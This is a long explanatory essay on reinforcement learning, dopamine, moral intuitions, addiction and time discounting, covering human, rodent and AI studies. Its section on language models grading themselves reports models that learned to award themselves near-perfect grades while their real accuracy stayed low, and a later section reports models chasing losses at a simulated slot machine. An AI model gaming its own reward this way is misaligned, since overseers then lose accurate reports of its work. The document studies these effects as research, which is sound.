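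Crockett explains the difference by *pruning*. A planner can be thought of as searching a tree whose branches are possible sequences of events. On this account, a Pavlovian response can interrupt the search, just as it can interrupt bodily movement. When the planner reaches something awful, it tends to stop following that branch, so later events on the branch count for less.

Suppose each life counts as 1, so that a full search gives flipping the switch a value of 5 − 1 = 4 in both cases. Suppose also that pruning halves the weight of the man's death and of everything that depends on it. In the side-track case, the rescue is on a separate branch and keeps its full weight, so the value is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue follows the death on the same branch, so both lose half their weight and the value is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The planner therefore gives flipping the switch a lower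 value in the trapdoor case, although it has applied no rule against using people.

If people really pruned this heavily, they would make strange judgments. Someone who gave side effects half weight would divert the trolley from five people toward eight, because the eight deaths would count as only four. Either pruning is usually much weaker or something else corrects for it.

Cushman instead proposes that choosing a subgoal is itself a kind of action with a stored value. A plan to stop the trolley with the man's body includes the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually led to bad results. A plan to divert the trolley includes no such subgoal. In this account, the aversion depends on what the person has learned. Pruning, by contrast, is a reflex, so it should also affect choices with no moral content, for instance by making people overlook a plan in which they lose money first and gain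 more later. Crockett cites evidence that people do prune such plans, even when doing so reduces their rewards. Ayars objects that explaining the role of intention within the model-free framework requires unsupported assumptions.

### Avoiding shocks for a stranger

*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on how people learn to avoid harming someone. Participants made repeated choices that could lead to painful electric shocks for themselves or a stranger, whereas in trolley cases people give an opinion about a single imaginary choice. After the session, the researchers were to deliver 10% of the shocks each person had accumulated. The analysis covered 36 people and 9,792 choices.

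In the first step of the task, participants chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own "zone" about 70% of the time and to the other picture's zone about 30% of the time. In the second step, participants chose between two more pictures in the zone they had reached and learned whether the result was a shock. The chance of a shock from each of these pictures changed slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

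The rare transitions show which kind of control a person is using. Suppose picture A usually leads to the blue zone but on one trial leads to the yellow zone, and a shock follows. A model-free learner becomes less likely to choose A, because choosing A led to a shock. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose A, because it associates the shock with the yellow zone and knows that the other picture, B, usually leads there.

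Participants mixed model-free and model-based behavior. Lockwood and colleagues fitted a weight to their choices, from 0 for purely model-free to 1 for purely model-based. The weight averaged 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. A separate analysis showed more model-free behavior on the stranger's behalf, but no less model-based behavior.

The difference came from what people did after a shock. They were more likely to abandon their first choice if the shock went to the stranger than if it went to themselves, whether or not that choice had caused it. When there was no shock, they behaved much the same for both, so it is unlikely that they were paying less attention to the stranger's outcomes. The change did the stranger no measurable harm or good, since participants accumulated about as many shocks for the stranger as for themselves.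 The researchers had designed the task so that neither kind of control would avoid more shocks than the other.

The sample is small for a difference of this size. A person might also, out of guilt, drop a choice that hurt someone, without any change in how they learn. Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have followed a more complex strategy that only looks model-free.

The researchers also compared people's behavior in the task with their moral opinions. Those who most firmly rejected harming one person to help several were the most model-free when protecting the stranger, as the theory predicts. But people who showed more model-free learning also tended to judge acts by how much suffering they cause, whereas Cushman's account predicts that they would judge acts by how unpleasant they are to perform. The researchers suggest that this happened because model-free learning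 in their task meant reacting to the latest outcome. A reaction to a shock a few seconds ago may have little in common with an aversion formed in childhood. These comparisons were exploratory and included only 36 people, so they can't settle the matter.

### Learning whether to trust rules

Ayars had asked for evidence that different histories lead to different moral judgments. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) provides some from four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each person faced 13 dilemmas based on historical events, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In each dilemma, a moral rule favored one option and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favored the other. After choosing, participants read what happened as a result. For half, the cost-benefit option always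 turned out well and the rule option badly, while the other half saw the reverse.

In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last when such choices turned out well. When following rules turned out well, that share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. The dilemmas also avoided the usual confound between following a rule and doing nothing, because the rule sometimes required people to act and sometimes required them to hold back.

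Maier and colleagues think many participants were learning about strategies rather than acts. In ordinary model-free learning, a bad result after pushing someone lowers the value of pushing. In strategy learning, it lowers the value of the method that recommended the push. Someone who reached the decision by weighing costs and benefits will trust that method less in the next dilemma, even if the next dilemma involves tax records and no pushing. One of their models uses the familiar prediction-error rule for this:

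Q(strategy) ← Q(strategy) + α[M − Q(strategy)]

Here M is the person's own judgment of how right or wrong the decision turned out to be. Another model learns the probability that each strategy will lead to a good result, which makes it model-based. It was the best fit for most participants in the second experiment when cost-benefit choices succeeded.

When following moral rules led to good outcomes, strategy learning best explained the behavior of only 28% of participants. Most of the others seemed to learn something cruder: whether acting or holding back tends to turn out well. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because cost-benefit reasoning is a single method, while there are many moral rules. A person who learns that telling the truth leads to good outcomes hasn't learned whether to obey a rule against stealing.

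What people learned carried over to other questions. Those who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed agreed more with statements in favor of harming a few to help many. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two charities. One promoted trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other supported conventional medical research. The first charity received an average of £97.70 from people who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed and £86.73 from those who had seen rules succeed.

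That difference is modest, and in the larger third experiment the effect on donations was statistically clear among participants whose choices showed strategy learning, but not across all participants. In the fourth experiment, strategy learners showed the same pattern about two hours later in a seemingly unrelated study by other researchers, so they were probably not just trying to please the experimenters. Nobody knows whether the change would last a week.

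A test of model-free aversion, however, found no difference between the two groups. Participants imagined doing things that look harmful but would hurt nobody, such as firing a prop gun. If the dilemmas had changed the stored values of harmful acts, the groups should have reacted differently. So the experiments show that moral choices depend on past consequences, as Cushman and Crockett would expect, but give no sign that the dilemmas changed anyone's aversion to particular acts. They also show that people can come to rely on rules by noticing that rules work. A refusal to break a promise might therefore come from experience with promises, or from a general lesson that overriding rules on one's own judgment tends to turn out badly.

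### Habits that do not depend on value

All of this assumes that a habit is a stored value, high if the act was rewarded and low if it was punished. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues question that assumption, pointing to an older view, held by William James and other early psychologists, that people form habits by repeating an act, whether or not it was rewarded. The review *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* also describes habits as links between a context and a response that work independently of a person's goals. Reward still matters on this view, because people tend to repeat rewarded acts, but the habit itself contains no record of how good the act was.

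Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a possible mechanism in mice. To get a reward, the mice had to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. In the front of the striatum, dopamine behaved much like a reward prediction error. In the tail, at the back, dopamine rose when the mice moved to the side opposite the recorded half of the brain and barely responded to reward.

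The signal in the tail looked like an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it expected to take that action. Suppose H is the strength of a mouse's tendency to go left after a high tone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each time the mouse goes left, the update is:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

The formula does not include reward. If H starts at 0 and α is 0.5, H rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three trials. The error, 1 − H, shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 as the action becomes predictable.

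Accordingly, dopamine in the tail declined as the mice learned the task, and rose again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Larger or smaller rewards than usual made no clear difference to it. When the researchers triggered dopamine there as the mice made a choice, the mice became more likely to make that choice after similar sounds. But they neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the same stimulation, so the stimulation doesn't seem to have felt good or bad.

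In computer simulations, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it kept repeating the random choices it started with. A learner that also had reward prediction errors mastered the task, and learned faster than one with reward prediction errors alone. The reward-based part found the right response, and the repetition-based part then took over. The mice showed a similar shift. Switching off neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but it disrupted their choices more and more once they were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

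This is strong evidence for value-free learning in one brain region during one task, but it isn't direct evidence about morality. The tail of the striatum also responds to threats, which the action prediction error doesn't explain. Still, the finding weakens the common inference that an animal that keeps pressing a lever for unwanted food is acting on an outdated value. The animal might instead be repeating what it has practiced, and the standard devaluation test can't distinguish between the two.

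Letting the rat keep earning the unwanted food could separate learning based on stored value from habits of repetition. Each press should lower the stored value of pressing, because the result is disappointing, but strengthen the habit. A brain that uses both kinds of learning would show some combination of these effects.

### How planning can change a habit

Model-free and model-based control also affect each other. Crockett suggests that people can train their stored values by imagining what would happen and compares this to a family of algorithms called *Dyna*. A Dyna agent updates its stored values from real experiences. Between them, it uses its model of the world to generate imaginary experiences and learns from those in the same way.

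Suppose a child has never pushed anyone down the stairs, so the stored value of pushing someone is 0. The child imagines the fall and the injury, which counts as a reward of −10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored value drops to −5 after one imagined push and to −7.5 after two. The child can now feel averse to pushing someone without working through the consequences again. This could explain why people feel strongly averse to violence they have never committed.

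Imagination could also weaken an aversion that has become useless. A trainee surgeon has to cut into living people, which most people have learned never to do. Thinking through how an operation saves the patient might gradually raise the stored value of cutting in that setting. It is unknown whether aversions to real violence change this way. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study showed no change in their reactions to imaginary harmful acts, but the 13 dilemmas gave them little reason to reconsider acts involving prop guns.

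If planning does train stored values, an automatic refusal may rest on reasoning that the person did years earlier, and any mistakes in that reasoning can carry over. Greene (2017) argues that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided moral intuitions.

### What an artificial agent would do

Suppose a care robot has learned never to give patients pills from a red bottle, because those pills used to make patients ill. The pharmacy now fills red bottles with a medicine that a patient urgently needs, and tells the robot about the change.

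A model-free robot will still avoid the red bottle, because the news doesn't change the value it has stored for that bottle. Avoiding the bottle also keeps the robot from learning that the pills are now safe, so the aversion can persist indefinitely after the reason for it is gone. If the harmful pills now come in blue bottles, which have always been safe, the robot will hand them over. Similarly, people who recoil from pushing a man off a bridge can be much less troubled by flipping a switch that kills him.

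A model-based robot can act on the news at once. It will give the pills from the red bottle if it predicts that they will help the patient and if it is rewarded for helping. But planning doesn't by itself make an agent care about patients. A robot rewarded for short visits could use the same ability to work out that sedating a patient shortens the visit.

A robot that learns by repetition will do whatever it has practiced most. If it has handed out white bottles a thousand times, it will tend to keep doing so, whether the practice was wise or an early accident. Its designers could distinguish such a habit from a stored value by varying the number of repetitions and the size of the reward separately. The habit gets stronger with practice regardless of the size of the reward, while a stored value settles at a level that depends on the reward and doesn't change with further repetition.

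Language models don't fit neatly into any of these categories, because policy-gradient training can do without stored values. If the return G in the policy-gradient formula is always 1, what remains is:

θ ← θ + α∇log π(a|s)

This makes whatever the agent has just done more likely, as a repetition habit would. When the agent generates its own actions, these updates cancel out on average, so they move it in no consistent direction, much like the simulated learner that had only action prediction errors. When developers supply the actions instead, by training a model on examples of good answers, the model learns to imitate them through the same formula. For many networks, the update also shrinks as the example becomes more predictable, as an action prediction error does.

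A language model that refuses to help with something dangerous might therefore be repeating refusals from its training, or it might be predicting the harm that its help would cause. A version of the devaluation test could help distinguish the two. Testers could give the model convincing evidence that a normally dangerous request is harmless and see whether it still refuses. They would also need to present a harmful request unlike any in its training, since a model that only repeats practiced refusals would be likely to comply.

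## Addiction as a fault in reward learning

A person with a drug addiction may keep taking the drug long after the pleasure has faded, even if it means losing a job or a marriage, while sincerely wanting to stop. This is puzzling if brains learn from prediction errors, because bad results should lower the drug's value until the person gives it up. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist Redish proposed that because many addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, they may corrupt the error signal that should correct their value.

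If Redish is right, a fault in the learning process can produce destructive behavior even when nothing is wrong with the reward. An artificial agent with the same learning rule might be vulnerable to the same fault.

### An error that never reaches zero

In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the value of an action catches up with the reward it brings, and the error falls to zero. But cocaine raises dopamine whether or not the user expected it. Redish represents this effect as a surge, D, that the drug adds to the prediction error:

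δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The "max" picks the larger of the two expressions, so the error can never fall below D, however high the drug's value already is.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, D is 1, and the drug brings no natural reward. On the first use, the error is 1 and the drug's value rises from 0 to 0.1. On the second use, the first expression gives −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, but the error stays at 1, so the value rises to 0.2. Every later use adds another 0.1. The table compares this with two ordinary rewards.

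| Times experienced | Value of an ordinary reward of 1 | Value of an ordinary reward of 10 | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 6.51 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |

After about 100 uses, the drug's value passes that of a natural reward worth 10, and it keeps rising. Without the "max", the drug's value would settle at 1, like the value of an ordinary reward of that size.

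In Redish's simulations, the drug also brought an ordinary reward of 1, and the surge was only 0.025. The ordinary reward made the drug attractive at first, and the surge slowly made it the dominant choice. The simulated users still responded to incentives. They chose the drug less often when the alternative reward was larger, as people do when researchers offer them money instead of cocaine. Their drug use also fell when the price rose, though less steeply than their consumption of natural rewards did.

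Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value grows without limit, since the brain adapts to drugs. In another version of the model, each use of the drug weakens the effect of all rewards and surges by 1%. In the example above, the drug's value would then level off at about 10, but the natural reward would shrink. After 69 uses, both would be worth 5. So a limit on the drug's value does not necessarily protect the user.

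Redish's model is an alternative to an older economic theory, Becker and Murphy's "rational addiction", in which users correctly judge that continuing is their best option, given how much they care about the future. In Redish's model, users are mistaken, because they eventually give up larger rewards for a smaller one. Redish also predicts that price will matter less to users as they gain experience with the drug.

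### Tests in rats

The model predicts that drugs should not produce blocking, the failure to learn about a new cue when an old one already predicts the reward. If a drug always produces a positive error, a rat should learn about every cue that comes with the drug. That could help explain why so many places and objects can set off a craving.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, showed that dopamine activity can cause learning. They taught rats that a tone predicted sugar water, then added a light. While some of the rats drank, the researchers used a laser to make their dopamine neurons fire. When the light later came on alone, these rats responded to it more strongly than rats that got the same stimulation between trials, though the difference was clear only on the first of three test trials. The stimulation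 had not made the drink more attractive. In a separate test, rats given the stimulation kept returning for a drink even after plain water had replaced the sugar water.

The evidence from real drugs is much weaker. Panlilio and colleagues tested cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues argued in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders* (2014) that cocaine was a poor choice because it inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons as well as slowing the removal of dopamine. They tested nicotine in 134 rats instead, because it increases the short bursts of firing that are thought to carry the error.

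The rats received food or nicotine for ten days, then for four more days with a new cue. For some rats, an earlier cue already predicted the reward. The rats then had two levers, one of which switched on the new cue. A rat with no interest in the cue would press each lever about half the time. With food, rats made 69% of their presses on the cue's lever if nothing else had predicted the food, and 59% if the earlier cue had. This drop is called blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%.

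Jaffe and colleagues took this as evidence that nicotine is not subject to blocking. But the 55% was not reliably above chance. If rats barely learn about a cue even when nothing else predicts the nicotine, there is little learning to block. The researchers then looked at the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 91% of their presses for the first cue and 74% for the second. The drop was not statistically significant, but a test with seven rats could easily miss a real drop.

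In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) counts the result as a success for the model in the minority of animals that overvalue the drug. That reading is generous, but a theory of addiction need not describe every person or rat that takes drugs, since most do not become addicted.

Redish's review also reports a clearer failure of the model. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under Redish's model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value because even a small dose produces a positive error, but the rats' behavior did not fit that prediction. Campbell and colleagues' experiment with artificial dopamine also counts against the model, since the response to the stimulation shrank once an odor predicted it. Brains may be able to cancel part of a dopamine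 surge that the model assumes cannot be canceled.

There is better evidence for the model's prediction that experienced users will have two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug, whereas a fully predicted natural reward produces only the surge at the cue. Researchers have since observed both surges in rats taking cocaine. But they appear in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, while the model has only one dopamine signal.

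It is also unclear how much rats value cocaine. In one common test, a rat must press a lever once for the first dose, twice for the second, four times for the third, and so on, until it gives up. Rats work harder for cocaine than for sweetened water in this test, but most choose the sweetened water when offered both. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, perhaps habit in the first and planning in the second. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers the simpler explanation that cocaine, a stimulant, makes rats press any lever more. When the experimenters added a ten-minute wait after each dose to let the stimulant effect wear off, rats worked no harder for cocaine than for sweetened water.

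### Compulsive habits

Another account of addiction is that drug-taking starts as a goal-directed act and becomes a habit. Cues linked to the drug then lead the user to take it, whatever effect they now expect.

Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a test of this idea in 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 people with no history of drug abuse. Participants learned actions that earned points toward money or prevented an unpleasant electric shock. The researchers then made some outcomes worthless, as in the devaluation test for rats. After long training with rewards, the cocaine users were less sensitive to this change. The actions had nothing to do with drugs, so the result suggests a general tendency toward habit. The study can't show whether cocaine caused that tendency or whether people who already had it were more likely to become dependent.

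*Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) connects the habit account to prediction errors. In rats that have taken cocaine for only a short time, a cue for the drug releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. After prolonged use, that response declines and another appears in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that supports habits. Keiflin and Janak suggest that cocaine speeds up a shift that also occurs with natural rewards. But a later study found greatly reduced dopamine signals in both regions in rats whose cocaine use had escalated, so the shift may help to form the habit without being needed to maintain it.

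The habit account can also explain why people take drugs they wish they could refuse. Redish's original model has no such conflict, because the user always picks what currently seems best. Keiflin and Janak describe a newer model by Keramati and Gutkin that assigns values to actions at several levels, from broad choices to small movements. The drug inflates the values of small, practiced movements most, so a smoker might give a low value to "have a cigarette" but a very high value to "reach for the packet".

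Habit can't fully explain addiction, though. A person who robs a shop to pay for drugs has to plan the robbery, and may never have committed one before. Redish's review treats addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, including inflated values, rapid habit formation, false beliefs about the drug and steep discounting of the future, so two people with the same addiction could need different treatments.

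### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that dopamine makes animals want things rather than enjoy them. Rats' facial expressions show pleasure or disgust at a taste, so researchers can measure enjoyment separately from effort. Changing rats' dopamine changed how hard they would work for a reward but did not change their expressions, while drugs that act on the brain's opioid system did. Experiments in the 1960s had already found that people given electrical brain stimulation did not always repeat the most pleasant stimulation most often.

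On this view, addiction is excessive wanting, and a person can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. This is compatible with much of Redish's model, which has no term for pleasure. Redish suggests that the value of a state corresponds to wanting.

The theories differ on whether wanting can change without learning. Berridge, as quoted by the podcast Hear This Idea (2020), accepts that dopamine neurons follow the temporal-difference model well when a reward's value changes only through learning. But wanting can also change with the state of the body. In a 2013 experiment by Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that a lever predicted a disgustingly salty solution, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then made the rats salt-deficient. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, although they had never experienced the solution as pleasant. A model-free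 learner would have needed to taste the solution again before approaching the lever.

Drugs may increase wanting in a similar way. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats that had received cocaine and then gone without it pressed a lever more in response to a cue for reward, while rats that had never received cocaine did not. Cocaine also made the rats' behavior more habitual in the same research, so one drug history can increase both wanting and habit.

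A standard reinforcement learning program has rewards, values and prediction errors, but no separate quantity for enjoyment and no bodily state that rescales its values. It could reproduce Redish's fault, but not Berridge's unless someone added what is missing.

### Parkinson's medication and gambling

The best human evidence that changing dopamine signals can change behavior comes from patients taking prescribed drugs for Parkinson's disease. The disease destroys dopamine neurons, and doctors often treat it with *dopamine agonists*, medicines that activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, occasionally with ruinous results for their families.

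Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*. At least one of four impulse control disorders affected 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of those not taking one. Across the whole sample, 5.0% had a gambling problem and 5.7% bought things compulsively. A survey like this can't prove that the agonists were responsible, partly because doctors tend to give them to younger patients, who are more prone to these problems anyway. But the behavior often fades when doctors reduce or stop the agonist, which is hard to explain if the medicine plays no part.

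Agonists stimulate dopamine receptors for hours, whatever the patient is doing, whereas the surge in Redish's model comes at the moment of drug-taking. This steady stimulation may lead to compulsive gambling by hiding the dips in dopamine that normally follow a disappointing result. Suppose a bet wins or loses 10 with equal probability, so it averages 0. If losses have only a quarter of their normal effect on learning, the patient's estimate of the bet's value settles at 6 instead of 0, because the error of 4 after a win then balances the error of −16 after a loss, at quarter weight. An increase in wanting, with no change in learning, could also produce compulsive gambling, so the Parkinson's evidence is consistent with both theories.

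The finding also doesn't show that the patients' moral beliefs changed. Someone who secretly gambles away the family's savings may still think it is as wrong as before. Judged by conduct, though, the gambling is a large change in how that person treats others. About five in six of the patients on agonists showed none of the four problems.

People also develop gambling problems without any drug. Redish's review describes a model in which a win raises the value of a situation, but a loss can lead the gambler to conclude that the situation was different. For example, a gambler who wins at a slot machine on Sunday and loses on Monday might decide that machines pay only on weekends, and so continue to place a high value on weekend play. This could explain why many problem gamblers had a large early win and why they explain away their losses. The fault is in how the agent divides the world into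 states, and an artificial agent that has to learn its own states could conceivably have the same fault.

### A drug in the game of Snake

Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, propose that engineers could diagnose harmful behavior in AI as psychological disorders and treat it by retraining, as in therapy, or by adjusting the agent's reward signals, as in medication. The same researchers applied this idea to addiction in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018). They trained a Q-learning agent to play Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid, grows when it eats, and dies if it hits a wall or itself.

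The grid had 8 × 8 squares, and the snake started with a length of 4. A healthy seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one square longer. A "drug" fruit gave k times that reward but made the snake u squares longer, so the rest of the game became harder. The discount factor was 0.9. The researchers compared three settings:

| Setting | Reward for the drug | Growth from the drug |
|---|---|---|
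| Baseline (k = 0, u = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Mild drug (k = 1.5, u = 4) | 30 | 4 |
| Strong drug (k = 6, u = 8) | 120 | 8 |

The paper defines addiction as the compulsive pursuit of short-term rewards at the expense of the agent's long-term total. In its mathematical version, an agent is addicted when eating the drug leads to a worse future than eating a seed, but the agent gives eating the drug a higher Q-value.

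The mathematical version doesn't match the verbal one. A Q-value already includes discounted future rewards. If the estimates are accurate, an agent that meets both conditions is correctly choosing the larger discounted return, because the immediate gain outweighs the later loss. By the same test, a person who accepts $100 today in exchange for losing $10 tomorrow would count as addicted.

After training, the agents in the two drug settings had settled into mediocre play and scored much lower than the baseline agents. They ate slightly more drugs than healthy seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these agents may have got stuck in a poor strategy that more exploration could fix. The lower scores are also weak evidence of addiction, because the drug made the snake much longer and the game harder to learn.

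The researchers also derived a condition that should guarantee addiction:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

Here n is the width of the grid and L₀ is the snake's starting length. The condition requires the drug's extra immediate reward to exceed the most the agent could lose later. The strong drug does not meet this condition, although the paper says it does. With k = 6 and γ = 0.9, the left side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, while the right side is 64 − 4 = 60. In terms of reward, the drug offers an extra 100, against a possible discounted loss of 1,080.

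To meet the condition, k would have to be above 55. A second condition in the paper requires the growth u to be larger than k, so a single fruit would make the snake at least 60 squares long on a board of 64. The first condition is sufficient but not necessary, so addiction is still possible when it fails, but the experiment didn't test the case the theory covers.

The paper presents its agent as an extension of Redish's model, but the agent has no surge D. Its drug is just a large ordinary reward. With enough experience, the agent's estimate comes to match that reward and the error goes to zero, whereas no amount of experience removes the error in Redish's model. The agent can also learn exactly how much harm the extra length does. The designer of the Snake game can fix the problem by lowering the reward for the fruit, but a designer facing Redish's fault would have to repair the calculation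 of the error.

Programmers could tell the two apart more easily than neuroscientists can, because they can read an agent's prediction errors directly. They would train the agent until its behavior stopped changing, then check whether the drug still produced a positive error on average. They could build a truly addicted Snake agent by applying Redish's floor to the error whenever the snake ate the fruit. The fault could also arise by accident, for instance if a programmer added a bonus to the error instead of the reward and stopped the error from falling below that bonus. The fault requires a stored value that can keep growing, which GRPO training of language models does not use.

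### Language models that grade themselves

The term *wireheading* comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. In AI it means controlling the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. Africa and Ting (2026) tested a simple form of it in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* by letting models set their own reward.

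In one experiment, two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained for 500 rounds with a policy-gradient method to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarize news articles. In the control condition, the reward was an outside score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

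In the selfgrade condition, the agent's best strategy is to give itself a 1 every time. If honest grading would earn at most 0.2, the agent loses at least 0.8 in reward each time it grades honestly. This is true for any discount factor, so a far-sighted agent has the same reason to cheat as a short-sighted one.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews, where what counts as correct is clearer. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic but still inflated its grades.

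The learning rule worked correctly here, making highly rewarded outputs more likely. The main cause is a badly set reward, which Africa and Ting deliberately made depend on a number the model could choose.

Models in the honest condition, whose grades earned them nothing, still graded their summaries about 0.55 too high, so the reward was not the only cause. They may have learned to grade themselves generously from human text or earlier training. Part of the gap may also come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a model could grade it fairly and still appear overconfident.

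The models didn't have to find a hidden flaw or tamper with any code. A tendency to write high numbers would be enough to produce this result, even if the models had no idea that the numbers were rewards. It is therefore weaker evidence of a motive than cases in which models reason explicitly about their graders, but it shows that a reward channel under the model's control can crowd out the task within a few hundred rounds.

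### Language models at the slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports experiments in which language models played a slot machine that lost money on average. Like problem gamblers, the models sometimes raised their bets to win back losses, reasoned that a win was "due" after a losing streak, and overestimated their control over the outcome. They went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their bets and set their own targets.

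Some of that increase is arithmetic. A player who starts with $100 and must bet $10 at a time can't go broke in fewer than ten rounds, while a player who can bet everything can go broke in one. Bankruptcy alone is therefore a poor measure of compulsion. Chasing losses is better evidence because it shows how the model changes its bets.

A fault like the one Redish described is an unlikely cause. The models' weights did not change during play, so no prediction error was raising the value of gambling from one round to the next. A model can learn from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, as Llama did in Demircan and colleagues' text game, but that kind of learning should have shown the models that the machine was a bad bet. The experiment also didn't train the models on a badly set reward, although a prompt telling a model to reach a target could encourage large bets.

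Imitation is the most natural explanation. Human writing contains many descriptions of gamblers who double their bets or wait for their luck to turn, and a model that predicts text well will have learned these patterns. The researchers argue that the models do more than mimic, because they found internal features that influenced whether a model played safely or took risks. But a network could acquire such features by learning to predict text about gambling.

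Reward training might still have made the tendency stronger or weaker. To find out, researchers could test a model on the same slot machine before and after reinforcement learning, keep the prompts fixed, and limit the size of the bets so that both versions face the same risk of ruin.

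## Discounting and short-term choice

An agent can do great harm even when its reward counts that harm in full, provided the harm comes late enough. Suppose an act brings a reward of 1 now and a harm of 100 fifty steps later. The agent multiplies the harm by its discount factor, γ, once for each step of delay:

| Discount factor | Weight of the harm now | Value of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
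| 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Acts |
| 0.99 | 60.5 | −59.5 | Refuses |
| 0.999 | 95.1 | −94.1 | Refuses |

The three agents get the same rewards and predict the same harm. The choice switches at a discount factor (γ) of about 0.912. The first agent would also refuse if the harm came on the next step, so its choice does not show that it cares less about the victim.

The effect of a discount factor also depends on how long each step is. For a robot that makes one decision a day, γ = 0.99 discounts a harm of 100 to 60.5 if it is fifty days away. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, the same γ discounts a harm of 100 to 0.24 if it is one minute away, so the robot would accept that harm for an immediate reward of 1.

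### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Multiplying by γ once per step is called *exponential discounting*. If two rewards are delayed equally, their values shrink by the same proportion, so the agent's preference between them stays the same. With γ = 0.6 per day, a reward of 15 tomorrow is worth 9 today, so the agent takes 10 now instead. It would make the same choice if both rewards were ten days further off.

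People and other animals usually behave differently. The value they give a reward drops quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that, a pattern called *hyperbolic discounting*. In its simplest form, a reward of size A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + D) now:

| When the smaller reward comes | Value of 10 | Value of 15 a day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
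| In 1 day | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| In 10 days | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 |

A person who discounts this way plans to wait for the 15, then takes the 10 once it is available, although they have learned nothing new. The same reversal can affect promises. Someone can sincerely agree to help a friend move house a week from Saturday and then stay in bed that morning.

Economists distinguish naive people, who don't foresee that their preferences will reverse, from sophisticated ones, who do and may commit themselves in advance. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) traces this work to the 1990s. It also describes a simpler formula, the β-δ model, which gives immediate rewards extra weight over all later ones.

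Hyperbolic discounting can be reasonable when a promised reward might never come and the agent doesn't know how likely that is. A promise that has held for ten days is probably reliable, so waiting an eleventh day adds little risk.

### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

Temporal-difference learning with a single discount factor γ produces exponential discounting, which makes hyperbolic choice hard to explain if brains learn this way. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible explanation found in mice. Each of four odors signaled a different wait for water, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Dopamine neurons generally responded less to odors that meant a longer wait, but the response fell off much faster in some neurons than in others.

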